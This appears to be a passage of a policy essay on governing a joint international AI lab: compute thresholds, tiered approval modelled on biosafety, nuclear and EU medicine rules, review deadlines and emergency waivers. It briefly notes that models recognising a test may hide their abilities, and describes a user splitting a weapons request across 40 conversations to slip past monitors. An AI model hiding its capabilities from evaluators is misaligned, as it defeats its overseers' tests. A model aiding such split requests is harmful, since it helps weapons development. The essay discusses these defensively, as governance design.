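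An obsolete benchmark can stop too many runs or too few. If every new model scores above the danger threshold, the test stops every run and the council can't use it to tell which models are more dangerous. If models have seen the questions or learned to recognise the test, they may hide what they can do, and dangerous runs may continue. In either case, management should be able to add a better test immediately but should need the council's approval to retire the old one. While the council considers the replacement, it could for 60 days let runs that fail the old test continue if they pass the new one.

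Efficiency gains are the hardest case because they make a compute threshold laxer without anyone changing it. Management can truthfully say it has loosened nothing, and governments can easily put off a review that requires them to agree on a new figure, as the EU has shown.

A joint lab could instead lower its threshold automatically every six months, in line with measured efficiency, unless the council votes to keep the old figure. With efficiency tripling each year, 10^26 would fall to about 5.8 × 10^25 after six months and 3.3 × 10^25 after a year. By then the example lab could do up to 38 runs of that size a year, which is too many for separate votes. The council would have to exempt runs that only repeat known abilities, or vote to stop lowering the threshold. But if the governments couldn't agree, the rule would become too strict rather than ineffective.

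### The policy, its annex and expiry dates

The lab's safety policy should state which dangers it covers, who votes and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. A technical annex can list the threshold figures, the names of the tests and the number of attempts. Eight founding members should have to agree to change the policy, while six can loosen the requirements in the annex.

Management will be tempted to call every change technical, and Anthropic's footnote on insiders shows how much a small technical edit can do. A change belongs in the policy if it removes a kind of danger, a class of attacker or a category of votes. OpenAI's deletion of persuasion would have met this test because it removed a kind of danger. If any two members say within 14 days that a proposed annex change belongs in the policy, the change should require the higher majority.

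The lab should also have only one set of definitions. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. This is understandable for a company that answers to several governments, but in a joint lab, differing definitions would let management pick whichever one avoided a vote.

Expiry dates can force a review that people would rather postpone. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object, so the expiry date does little to force a review. MacAskill's draft treaty would have members agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Technical figures need a much shorter limit, because if efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold will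 be more than 200 times too lax after five years.

Every loosening of a threshold should therefore expire after a year, and the earlier, stricter figure should return unless the council renews the change. Without that return, a deadlocked council would leave the lab with no threshold. Any four founding members could, however, block a renewal to win something unrelated. Spreading the expiry dates over the year would at least keep them from blocking every renewal at once.

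## Keeping routine work out of approval

Fourteen kinds of decision at the example lab need a council vote. The lab also makes thousands of smaller decisions a year, and those need rules too, even if the rule for most of them is that nobody files anything. The basic choice between approval, notification, reporting and nothing needs one refinement, which is to separate notices that come before a decision from those that come after it:

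| Tier | What management does | Examples at the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Waits for the council's vote | Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, releasing a frontier model, publishing weights |
| Notice before acting | Tells the council, then waits a set time in case it objects | Training a model with 10^25 FLOP, first moving a model to an approved site abroad |
| Notice afterwards | Acts, then tells the council at once or in the quarterly report | Switching off a dangerous model, tightening a threshold, allowing a listed military use |
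| No filing | Keeps its own records | Small tuning jobs, copies between approved servers, replacing chips |

The lowest tier is a de minimis exemption, under which matters below a stated size or risk require neither approval nor notification. For small tuning jobs, the quarterly report would give only their number and total chip-hours.

It makes sense for the lab to notify the council before acting on a decision that the council might want to stop and couldn't easily reverse later. If the council could reverse it, notice afterwards is usually enough. Emergency measures should also require only notice afterwards.

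### How other fields sort their work

American biologists have worked under tiered rules for almost 50 years. NIH (2024) divides experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material that researchers have combined from different sources) and its synthetic equivalents into six groups. The strictest rules apply to giving a microbe drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if the change could make a disease harder to control. Such an experiment needs approval from NIH's director and a biosafety committee at the researcher's institution, after at least 15 days of public comment. Cloning the gene for a toxin so potent that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight can kill needs approval from an NIH office and the committee.

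Gene transfer into people and most work with disease-causing organisms need only the committee's approval. If the rules don't list an experiment, the researcher notifies the committee on the day work starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards. Researchers don't have to file anything for exempt experiments, such as those using a DNA sequence exactly as it exists in nature.

The NIH rules also cover experiments that fit two groups. An exempt experiment needs no notification or ordinary committee approval, but it must still follow the stricter rules for drug resistance, potent toxins and gene transfer into people. A joint lab likewise needs its stricter rules to override exemptions, so that a hazardous experiment requires a vote even if it uses far less compute than the threshold.

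A researcher doesn't need the NIH director's approval for an experiment equivalent to one the director has already approved. The experiments count as equivalent only if NIH staff find no substantive differences between them and no new information that changes the risk. A joint lab's inspectors could use the same test to require notification instead of approval for training runs that only repeat known abilities.

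NIH may soon stop letting researchers begin some work on the same day they notify their review committee. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), one committee member or a small group would approve low-risk work and minor amendments in advance. These reviewers could refer anything to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn. A joint lab could give one of the council's inspectors this role for decisions that are too small for nine governments to review but too risky to leave to management.

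American nuclear plants have more freedom. Under the rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces, the operator starts from the safety report behind its licence. It may change the plant without the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the answer to each of eight questions is no. Four questions concern more than a minimal increase in:

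- how often a known accident happens
- how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction
- the consequences of a known accident
- the consequences of a known malfunction

The other four concern whether the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, whether it exceeds or alters a design limit for the barriers around radioactive material, and whether it departs from the report's methods of evaluation. The operator must keep a written explanation of why the change needed no approval and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. A joint lab should send such a summary every quarter, because its models change much faster than reactors do.

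The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025) describe three main classes of change to medicines already on sale. For the most minor changes, Type IA, the company acts first and tells regulators within 12 months, or immediately in some cases. For Type IB changes, it tells regulators first and waits 30 days. Major changes, Type II, need approval first. Regulators can move a Type IB change up to Type II if it might significantly affect the medicine's quality, safety or effectiveness. They can also reject a Type IA change after the company has made it, and the company must then stop.

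Every system also needs a default for changes nobody foresaw. NIH requires only notification on the day work starts, whereas the EU usually treats an unclassified change as Type IB, so the company has to wait before making it. The European default suits a joint lab better because many dangerous effects in AI research come as a surprise.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, their risks, and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU has a similar tool for medicines, the post-approval change management protocol (PharmTech, 2025).

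A joint lab could attach such a plan to each release. If management expects to update a model's coding skills every month, it could ask the council to approve the method, the tests and the scores each update must achieve. One vote would then cover twelve updates. An update that failed a test, or used a method outside the plan, would fall under the ordinary rules.

### Seven questions for a changed model

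Many changes won't be in any plan, so the lab can write its own version of the nuclear questions to cover them. Management may change a released model without a vote if the answer to every question is no when the changed model is compared with the version the council last approved. The separate limit on total tuning still applies.

Suppose management wants to store each of the public model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the same chips can serve more users. It also wants to give the model a memory of each user's earlier conversations.

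| Question | 4-bit version | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model cross an agreed capability threshold? | No | No |
| Do its safeguards score below the minimum in the release plan? | No | No |
| Can it take a new kind of action without asking the user? | No | No |
| Does it reach users, or allow uses, that the council hasn't approved? | No | No |
| Does it lose a safeguard that would still work if the others failed? | No | No |
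| Could it cause a kind of harm that the lab's tests don't cover? | No | Yes |
| Does it make the lab's tests or monitors less effective? | No | Yes |

Management can't answer these questions for the 4-bit version without testing it, because compression might weaken the model's refusals. In this example, testers make 300 harmful requests and none succeeds. The model breaks into the simulated company network in 21 percent of attempts, compared with 22 percent before compression, and both rates are below the agreed threshold of 30 percent. Management can therefore make the change and mention it in the next quarterly report.

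The memory feature needs a council vote, even though it takes no training and no test score gets worse. A user could ask for help with a weapon in 40 harmless-looking pieces over two months, and the model would remember all of them. The lab's tests and monitors cover one conversation at a time, so they would probably miss this. Management could ask the council to accept the risk, or it could first build tests and monitors that follow a user across conversations. If the inspectors agreed that these worked, the last two answers would become no and the lab wouldn't need a vote. That would be better than approval because the lab would have fixed the problem.

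The question about losing a safeguard comes from the parallel rule for newer reactors. In CustomsMobile's copy, an operator needs approval for more than a minimal decrease in "defense in depth", or multiple layers of protection. A lab may be tempted to remove a filter because the model already refuses the same requests, but without the filter, a single jailbreak could get those requests answered.

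The lab should compare every change with the version the council last approved, to prevent small increases in risk from accumulating. They can accumulate under the nuclear rule because operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes their earlier changes. If each of ten changes raised a risk by a tenth, the risk would end up 2.6 times as high.

A lab should also be wary of copying the NRC's latest plans. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that any increase in risk is minimal. Operators with an approved checking programme could also change some evaluation methods without NRC review. This may be reasonable for reactors, which have decades of operating data. AI testing is much less mature, so the council should keep control of evaluation methods.

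### A year at the example lab

Suppose the example lab plans one unusually large training run, twice the size of the 90-day run, and many smaller ones:

| Size of each run in FLOP | Number of runs | Total in FLOP | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | Approval |
| 10^26 | 4 | 4 × 10^26 | Approval |
| 10^25 | 20 | 2 × 10^26 | Notice before acting |
| 10^24 | 100 | 10^26 | No filing |
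| 10^22 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^25 | No filing |

Together these runs take 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, almost all of the lab's yearly capacity of about 1.26 × 10^27. (The four runs at 10^26 need a vote because of the margin for error in the lab's estimates.)

If approval started at 10^25, the council would receive 25 requests a year for training runs alone, about as many as it would otherwise receive in total. If approval starts at 10^26 and notification at 10^25, it receives 5 requests and 20 notices a year, and the other 5,100 runs need no filing. The council still votes on 72 percent of the computation, and the notices cover another 16 percent.

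Lowering the notification threshold to 10^24 would add 100 notices but only 8 percent of the computation. If an official spent half an hour on each notice, each government's reading time would rise from 10 hours a year to 60. It's hard to see what the council would gain, since the smaller runs most likely to be dangerous already need approval under the rule on hazardous experiments.

A clause for the example lab might read:

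> Management must notify the council 14 days before starting a training run of 10^25 FLOP or more that does not need approval. Smaller runs need no filing. Runs count as one if they serve the same project or if the lab will use the resulting models together. The exemption for smaller runs never removes a duty to get approval under another rule. Before the 14 days end, any two founding members may call a vote on a notified run by giving written reasons.

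The 14 days need not delay most runs, because staff can prepare the data and test the code in the meantime.

### How the tiers can fail

The 5,100 unfiled runs together use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough for a run that should have gone to a vote. Management could also train twelve specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combine them in one product that passes each question to the right specialist. The total would be 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, but none of the twelve runs would need even a notice. Counting reused weights wouldn't catch this, because each model starts from scratch.

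The clause handles it by adding up related runs. The EU has similar rules for medicines. If a company files several changes as a group, the whole group follows the procedure for the most serious change. If a company makes the same Type IB or Type II change to several of its medicines, it must file one application covering all of them.

A cluster of runs just below 10^25 FLOP, with few just above, is one sign of splitting. Some of these runs may be innocent, since a team might trim a run slightly to avoid paperwork. A better sign is growth in the share of the lab's yearly computing capacity that goes to unfiled runs. The twelve specialist models would raise that share from 12 percent to about 20 percent if they displaced larger runs, and inspectors could investigate anything above 15 percent.

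Management can also put its own decisions in the wrong tier, sometimes by mistake. The nuclear industry and its regulator disagreed for years about how to read 10 CFR 50.59. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the commissioners to consult the public on guidance covering areas where industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. At the joint lab, someone outside the project should therefore sign the answers to the seven questions, and the inspectors should check a sample.

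Random sampling usually catches repeated mistakes but often misses a single grave one. Suppose management makes 400 changes to its models in a year without a vote and inspectors check 60 of them at random. If 20 of the changes belonged in a higher tier, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one did, they would have a 15 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore also check every change that brought a test score close to its limit and every feature that gives the model a new capability.

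When inspectors find a sorting mistake, management should have to undo the change until the council has voted, as EU companies must when regulators reject a Type IA change. If the mistakes keep favouring management, the inspectors could take over the sorting for six months. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires biosafety committees to publicly post the minutes of meetings held on or after 1 June 2025, with some redactions. Openness would help a joint lab too, and it could at least show every member government the full list of changes and their tiers.

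Notices are useless if nobody reads them. If no government asks about any of them for a year, that may mean they are going unread, although it could also mean that management chose its tiers well. The council can find out by having its inspectors include a few fake notices that any careful reader would challenge, such as one that describes training a model on virus genomes as routine. If most governments miss them, the lab is sending too many notices or the wrong people are receiving them. One of the inspectors could then read every notice on arrival and mark the few that ministers should see.

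The right to call a matter up for a vote gives governments a reason to read the notices. It also lets them obstruct work, since a called-up run needs the same majority as any reserved decision. If each member could act alone and without limit, all 20 notices could lead to votes. The clause requires two members to act together, and the council could also limit each member to two call-ups a year. That would allow at most nine call-ups a year, because each one would count against two members' limits. The members' written reasons should identify the risk that makes the run too serious for notification alone.

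The opposite failure is for staff to file everything to protect themselves. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure which category their experiments fall into to register them. That is sensible for one university, where an extra form adds little work. But if the example lab's staff filed notices for 2 percent of its 5,000 smallest runs, they would add 100 notices to the 20 that the council needs to see.

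Requiring approval for too many changes can also make a system less safe. Until 1999, the American nuclear rule required approval for any change that might increase certain risks, however slightly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators filed requests for many changes with little or no impact on the plant, and withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned that they would need approval. An AI lab might likewise keep an old filter because replacing it with a better one would require a vote.

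Two signs of over-filing are requests that the council approves without questions or conditions, and a growing number of notices about clearly exempt work. To discourage over-filing, the EU now requires a company that files an unclassified change as Type II to justify it in detail, according to LexBlog. The older guidelines required this only for Type IB. A joint lab could require the same justification for anything its staff file above the required tier, and return unnecessary filings without reviewing them.

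Staff will still request approval too often if they can't tell which decisions need it. NIH lets a biosafety committee ask whether a particular drug-resistance experiment needs the director's approval. The lab's inspectors could answer similar questions within two working days and keep a searchable list of their answers, so that other teams with the same question don't have to ask. Staff who follow a ruling, or who make an honest mistake without one, shouldn't face punishment.

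## Setting deadlines and what silence means

The lab's inspectors can tell a team within two working days whether a decision needs a vote. If it does, the team needs to know when the governments will answer and what happens if they don't. Both depend on the review clock, which is the set of rules for when a review starts, how long it may last and what silence means.

### The parts of a clock

The European Union's merger regulation (2004) sets an unusually complete timetable. Large companies that want to merge must notify the European Commission and wait. The review period starts on the working day after the Commission has complete information, so a company that leaves something out delays only its own merger.

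The Commission then has 25 working days to clear the merger or open an in-depth investigation. It gets 35 if the companies offer to change the deal or a member state asks to take over the case. An investigation may last another 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer changes late. Extensions can add at most 20 more, and only with the companies' agreement. The clock pauses only if a company's fault has forced the Commission to issue a formal demand for information or order an inspection. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved. Without pauses, the longest possible review takes 160 working days, or about seven months.

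Governments can still argue about when they had enough information. Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR* describes a July 2025 ruling on the 15 working days that a national authority has to refer a merger to the Commission. The EU's General Court held that this period starts only when someone actively sends the authority relevant and sufficient information, so merely informing it is not enough. By the same logic, a newspaper report about a planned release wouldn't count as a request for approval.

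Checking whether a file is complete also takes time. In Britain, officials who screen acquisitions for national security risks took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory filing in 2025–26, up from seven the year before, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025/26*. Their limit of 30 working days begins only after they accept the filing. A joint lab should give its inspectors five days to reject an incomplete file, and treat the file as complete if they don't respond in that time.

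### Five clocks compared

| What the government reviews | First period | Longer review | If the government doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU mergers | 25 working days | 90 more working days | The merger counts as approved |
| US mergers | 30 days | Until 30 days after the companies supply further information | The companies may merge, though the government can still sue |
| UK acquisitions that may affect national security | 30 working days | About 135 working days on average in 2024–25 | This didn't happen in 2025–26 |
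| Foreign investment in the US | 45 days | 45 more, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | The President may have to decide, within 15 days |
| First tests of a new drug in people in the US | 30 days | A hold, until the FDA lifts it | The tests may begin |

The drug rule shows that a regulator's silence can count as approval even when lives are at risk. The first tests usually involve few people, an ethics board must approve them separately, and the FDA can stop them at any time. But none of these protections would help once a lab had published a model's weights.

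Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an American merger law, companies may merge once the waiting period ends if the government hasn't acted to stop them. Silence isn't a finding that the merger is lawful, so the government can still challenge it years later. A joint lab could likewise treat silence as permission to start a project, while the governments keep the right to stop it.

### How long reviews take

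The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies. It has nine regular members, as many as the example lab, though all nine belong to one government. In 2025 its median first review took 45 days and its median review of a shorter type of filing took 30 days, both exactly the legal limit. When British officials decide to open an in-depth review, they take an average of 29 of their 30 working days to do so, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. A drafter who sets a 30-day deadline can therefore expect a wait of about 30 days.

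Harder cases take much longer. Detailed British assessments averaged about 135 working days, or 27 weeks, in 2024–25, according to Mondaq. In the United States, 114 of the 207 full notices filed in 2025 went on to an investigation, and cases that closed at that stage took a median of 91 days.

The American figures also understate the wait because, as Clifford Chance (2026) points out, they count only the days when the legal clock was running. American law stops that clock when Congress fails to fund the government, and funding gaps in 2025 and early 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total. One country's budget dispute shouldn't delay all nine members of the lab, so the lab's clock should keep running through national shutdowns and holidays.

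Companies can also withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. They did this with 51 notices in 2025, or 25 percent, up from 18 percent in 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) link refiling to cases that need more than 90 days. Refiling can suit both sides, because officials get more time and the company avoids a refusal, but it weakens the deadline. CFIUS also counts the second filing as a new notice, so a deal that took 180 days may appear in the statistics as two 90-day cases.

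A joint lab should publish how long reviews take, from management's first submission to the final answer. De Mooy wants similar annual figures for American reviews of AI models, and a public log of extensions.

### Decisions on the last day

A short deadline can speed up a review but also make it worse. The best evidence comes from the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised to decide most applications within a set time, initially six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. A drug wasn't automatically approved if the agency missed the deadline, but the agency could lose its fees if it missed too many.

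*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to turn out to be unsafe. The FDA replied that the deadlines were guidelines, which managers could miss if necessary (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports the exchange). FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, also found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five severe safety warnings but said many were missing from the FDA's records too.

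After the correction, the gap was smaller but still there. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times, but the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the gap noticeably.

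A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), reached a similar result. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. Among all new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

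Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more harm, whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and how many drugs already treated the same condition. They also got similar results when they compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same point in the review before deadlines existed. These checks address much of this concern, though the deadlines weren't assigned at random. The researchers suspect that the final discussions suffer most, including those about warning labels. For an AI model, the equivalent of a warning label would be limits on who may use it and for what.

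Abolishing deadlines wouldn't solve this. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even without a formal deadline. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects. Reviews without deadlines can also be very slow. The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

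A summary of this research for the Cato Institute suggests spreading approvals over time, or putting some approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" for another look. The example lab's council could do both. It votes about two dozen times a year, so it can avoid setting two deadlines in the same week or any in the last week of December. Its inspectors should finish their report by day 15, so that governments have two weeks to discuss it. If the council approves a request in the last three days before the deadline, an inspector who hasn't worked on the case could have five days to check the conditions before the approval takes effect.

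### Choosing a default

Whether silence should mean yes depends on which mistake would cost more. Let *q* be the chance that an unanswered request is one the governments should have refused, *Y* the cost of a wrong yes and *N* the cost of a wrong no. Approval is the better default when

*q* × *Y* < (1 − *q*) × *N*

Suppose the lab wants to release a new model that has no dangerous abilities beyond those of its current public model. Wrongly approving the release might cost $1 billion, because management can withdraw the model. Wrongly refusing it might cost $300 million, which is 30 days of delay at the $10 million a day assumed earlier. Silence should then mean approval unless more than 23 percent of unanswered requests should be refused. If the lab instead wants to publish a model's weights, wrongly approving the request might cost $100 billion, while wrongly refusing it might cost only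 $100 million because the council can approve the same model three months later. Silence should then mean refusal if even one in a thousand unanswered requests should be refused. All four costs are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse either answer.

Unanswered requests are probably riskier than average, since governments are slowest when a request is difficult or they disagree with each other. Treating silence as approval would do little harm in British investment screening, where 98.9 percent of transactions went ahead without intervention in 2025–26, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). It would also rarely apply there, because officials answered every accepted filing on time, as Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows. It would be riskier for a joint lab, whose list contains only decisions that someone has already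 judged serious.

De Mooy would let a company release its model if the American government missed its deadline. The government would then have to cite a specific legal power to keep restricting the model. This is a good rule for a private company facing a state that may be stalling, but it suits a joint lab less well, because the governments own the lab and have agreed that certain decisions need two-thirds of their votes. If a missed deadline always counted as approval, a minority could get a decision approved by stopping the council from meeting.

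The other possibility is escalation, where an unanswered request goes to someone more senior. CFIUS can refer unresolved cases to the President, who must decide within 15 days and announce the decision publicly. This makes one politician accountable for the result. Presidents decided only nine cases between 2016 and 2025, out of 2,263 notices, partly because companies often withdraw first. In a joint lab, the request would go to ministers, who know less about models than their officials do and may trade their votes for concessions on unrelated matters. Ministers can also fail to answer, so escalation still needs a default outcome.

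The council can apply all three defaults by deciding how to count each missing vote. EU merger law has a precedent. A member state that doesn't reply within 15 working days to a company's request to move a case to its national authority counts as having agreed. At the joint lab, a missing vote could count as yes, count as no, or pass to that government's minister, who would have ten days before it counted as no:

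| Decision | Days to vote | A missing vote |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that crosses no capability threshold | 14 | Counts as yes |
| Allow ordinary queries from a non-member state that inspectors have cleared | 30 | Counts as yes |
| Start a large training run | 30 | Goes to the minister |
| Give a frontier model tools and internet access inside the lab | 30 | Goes to the minister |
| Release a model that crosses a capability threshold | 30 | Goes to the minister |
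| Choose the company that builds the models | 60 | Goes to the minister |
| Give a non-member state any other access | 30 | Counts as no |
| Give AI systems more autonomy in research | 30 | Counts as no |
| Allow a military use that isn't on the list | 30 | Counts as no |
| Run a hazardous experiment | 30 | Counts as no |
| Loosen a safety threshold | 30 | Counts as no |
| Make a major research pivot | 30 | Counts as no |
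| Change the limits on a model's constitution | 60 | Counts as no |
| Pass intellectual property to a company | 60 | Counts as no |
| Give weights to a member government | 60 | Counts as no |
| Publish weights | 60 | Counts as no |

The table covers all 14 reserved decisions, two of them split by risk. Four go to ministers because wrongly approving them and wrongly refusing them would both do serious harm. A training run, for example, stops automatically if a test goes badly, which limits the harm of a wrong approval, but if silence approved the plan, nobody might have checked the tests. Wrongly refusing a request on research autonomy does less harm, because the lab keeps its current cap.

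Suppose five founding members, including the United States, vote for a request, nobody votes against it, and the other four miss the deadline. A minor release would go ahead, but a proposal to publish weights would fail. A release that crosses a capability threshold would go to the ministers of the four members that didn't vote. One yes from them would give it the six founding members it needs, but it would also need two-thirds of the votes.

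### Reviews at the pace of AI

Epoch AI finds that the leading model on its index of AI capabilities held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that time, and a 90-day review would last nearly twice as long as the lead itself. The average detailed British assessment takes almost four times as long as the median lead. A frontier lab that waited 90 days would often release a model that a rival had already beaten, though the model could still be useful.

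Three ordinary reviews can delay a model by 90 days if the council takes 30 days each to approve the training run, internal use and release, and each review starts only when management is ready to take that step.

Rolling review shortens the wait by letting governments read evidence as it arrives. The EU's medicines agency did this with the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine. It began reading the data in October 2020, received the formal application on 1 December and recommended approval on 21 December. The law allows up to 210 days for an ordinary evaluation, according to Citeline's *Centralised Procedure*.

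For the example lab, the savings might look like this:

| Review | Days added one after another | Days added with rolling review |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 30 | 0 |
| Internal use | 30 | 10 |
| Release | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 30 |

Management can file the training plan while the previous run is still using the chips, so reviewing it causes no delay. Governments receive the results from each checkpoint during the run, so when the 50-person trial ends, they have only its results left to read and need ten days to do so. They can read the release plan while they review the request for internal use. After approving internal use, they wait ten days to see how the model behaves with internet access, then take ten more to decide on release.

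Without the ten days for reading, management could send the worst test result the night before a vote. The Commission follows a similar rule when it consults national merger authorities on a final decision, normally sending them a summary and a draft at least ten working days before they meet.

Rolling review makes more work for governments, since they will read about some models that the lab later abandons. Inspectors who spend five months with a team may also start to share its hopes for the model, so the council could have someone new write the final recommendation.

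### Endless questions

A government can delay a decision without voting against it by asking more questions. If each of the nine governments sends its own list, and each list stops the clock for a week, a 30-day review takes 93 days. If they sent all their questions together, the clock would stop for only one week. Under the EU's merger rule, an ordinary question doesn't stop the clock at all.

Management can stall too, for example by answering slowly until a sympathetic government takes office. Citeline reports that the EU's medicines agency set a three-month limit for applicants to answer questions after finding that it had no rules on how long they could take. Two weeks should be enough for a lab that already has the data.

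The rules could read:

The review period starts when inspectors confirm that a request is complete, or after five days if they do not reply. A request may omit test results if management lists them and supplies them at least ten days before the vote. Governments must send their questions together, through the inspectors, within ten days. Management has five days to answer, and the review period pauses only while an answer is late. If an answer is more than two weeks late, the request lapses. The council may extend the review period once, by up to 15 days, if it gives written reasons. If management withdraws a request and files it again, the review resumes where it stopped, unless the plan has changed.

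Management might also leave out bad news and hope the deadline passes before anyone notices. The Commission can revoke a merger approval that rests on incorrect information from one of the companies, and its usual time limits then no longer apply. The council should have the same power over every approval, including those it gave by silence.

### Fixes that cannot wait

Management can already switch off a model or tighten a safeguard without a vote. Emergencies are harder to handle when the fix weakens a safeguard. Suppose staff discover that a filter on the public model is leaking patients' records to other users. Removing the filter would stop the leak but would need a vote, because the filter also blocks requests for help with weapons. Switching off the model would also stop the leak, but hospitals in nine countries now depend on it.

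EU merger law lets the Commission waive merging companies' duty to wait for approval, on conditions, after it weighs the harm from waiting against the threat to competition. A joint lab could keep one official from each founding member on call and pick three of them each week by rota. If all three agreed, the lab could immediately remove the filter for hospitals, whose staff it can identify, and suspend everyone else's access. Unless the council confirmed it, the permission would lapse after 14 days, which should give engineers time to build a new filter. Nobody should be able to use this route to publish or hand over weights.
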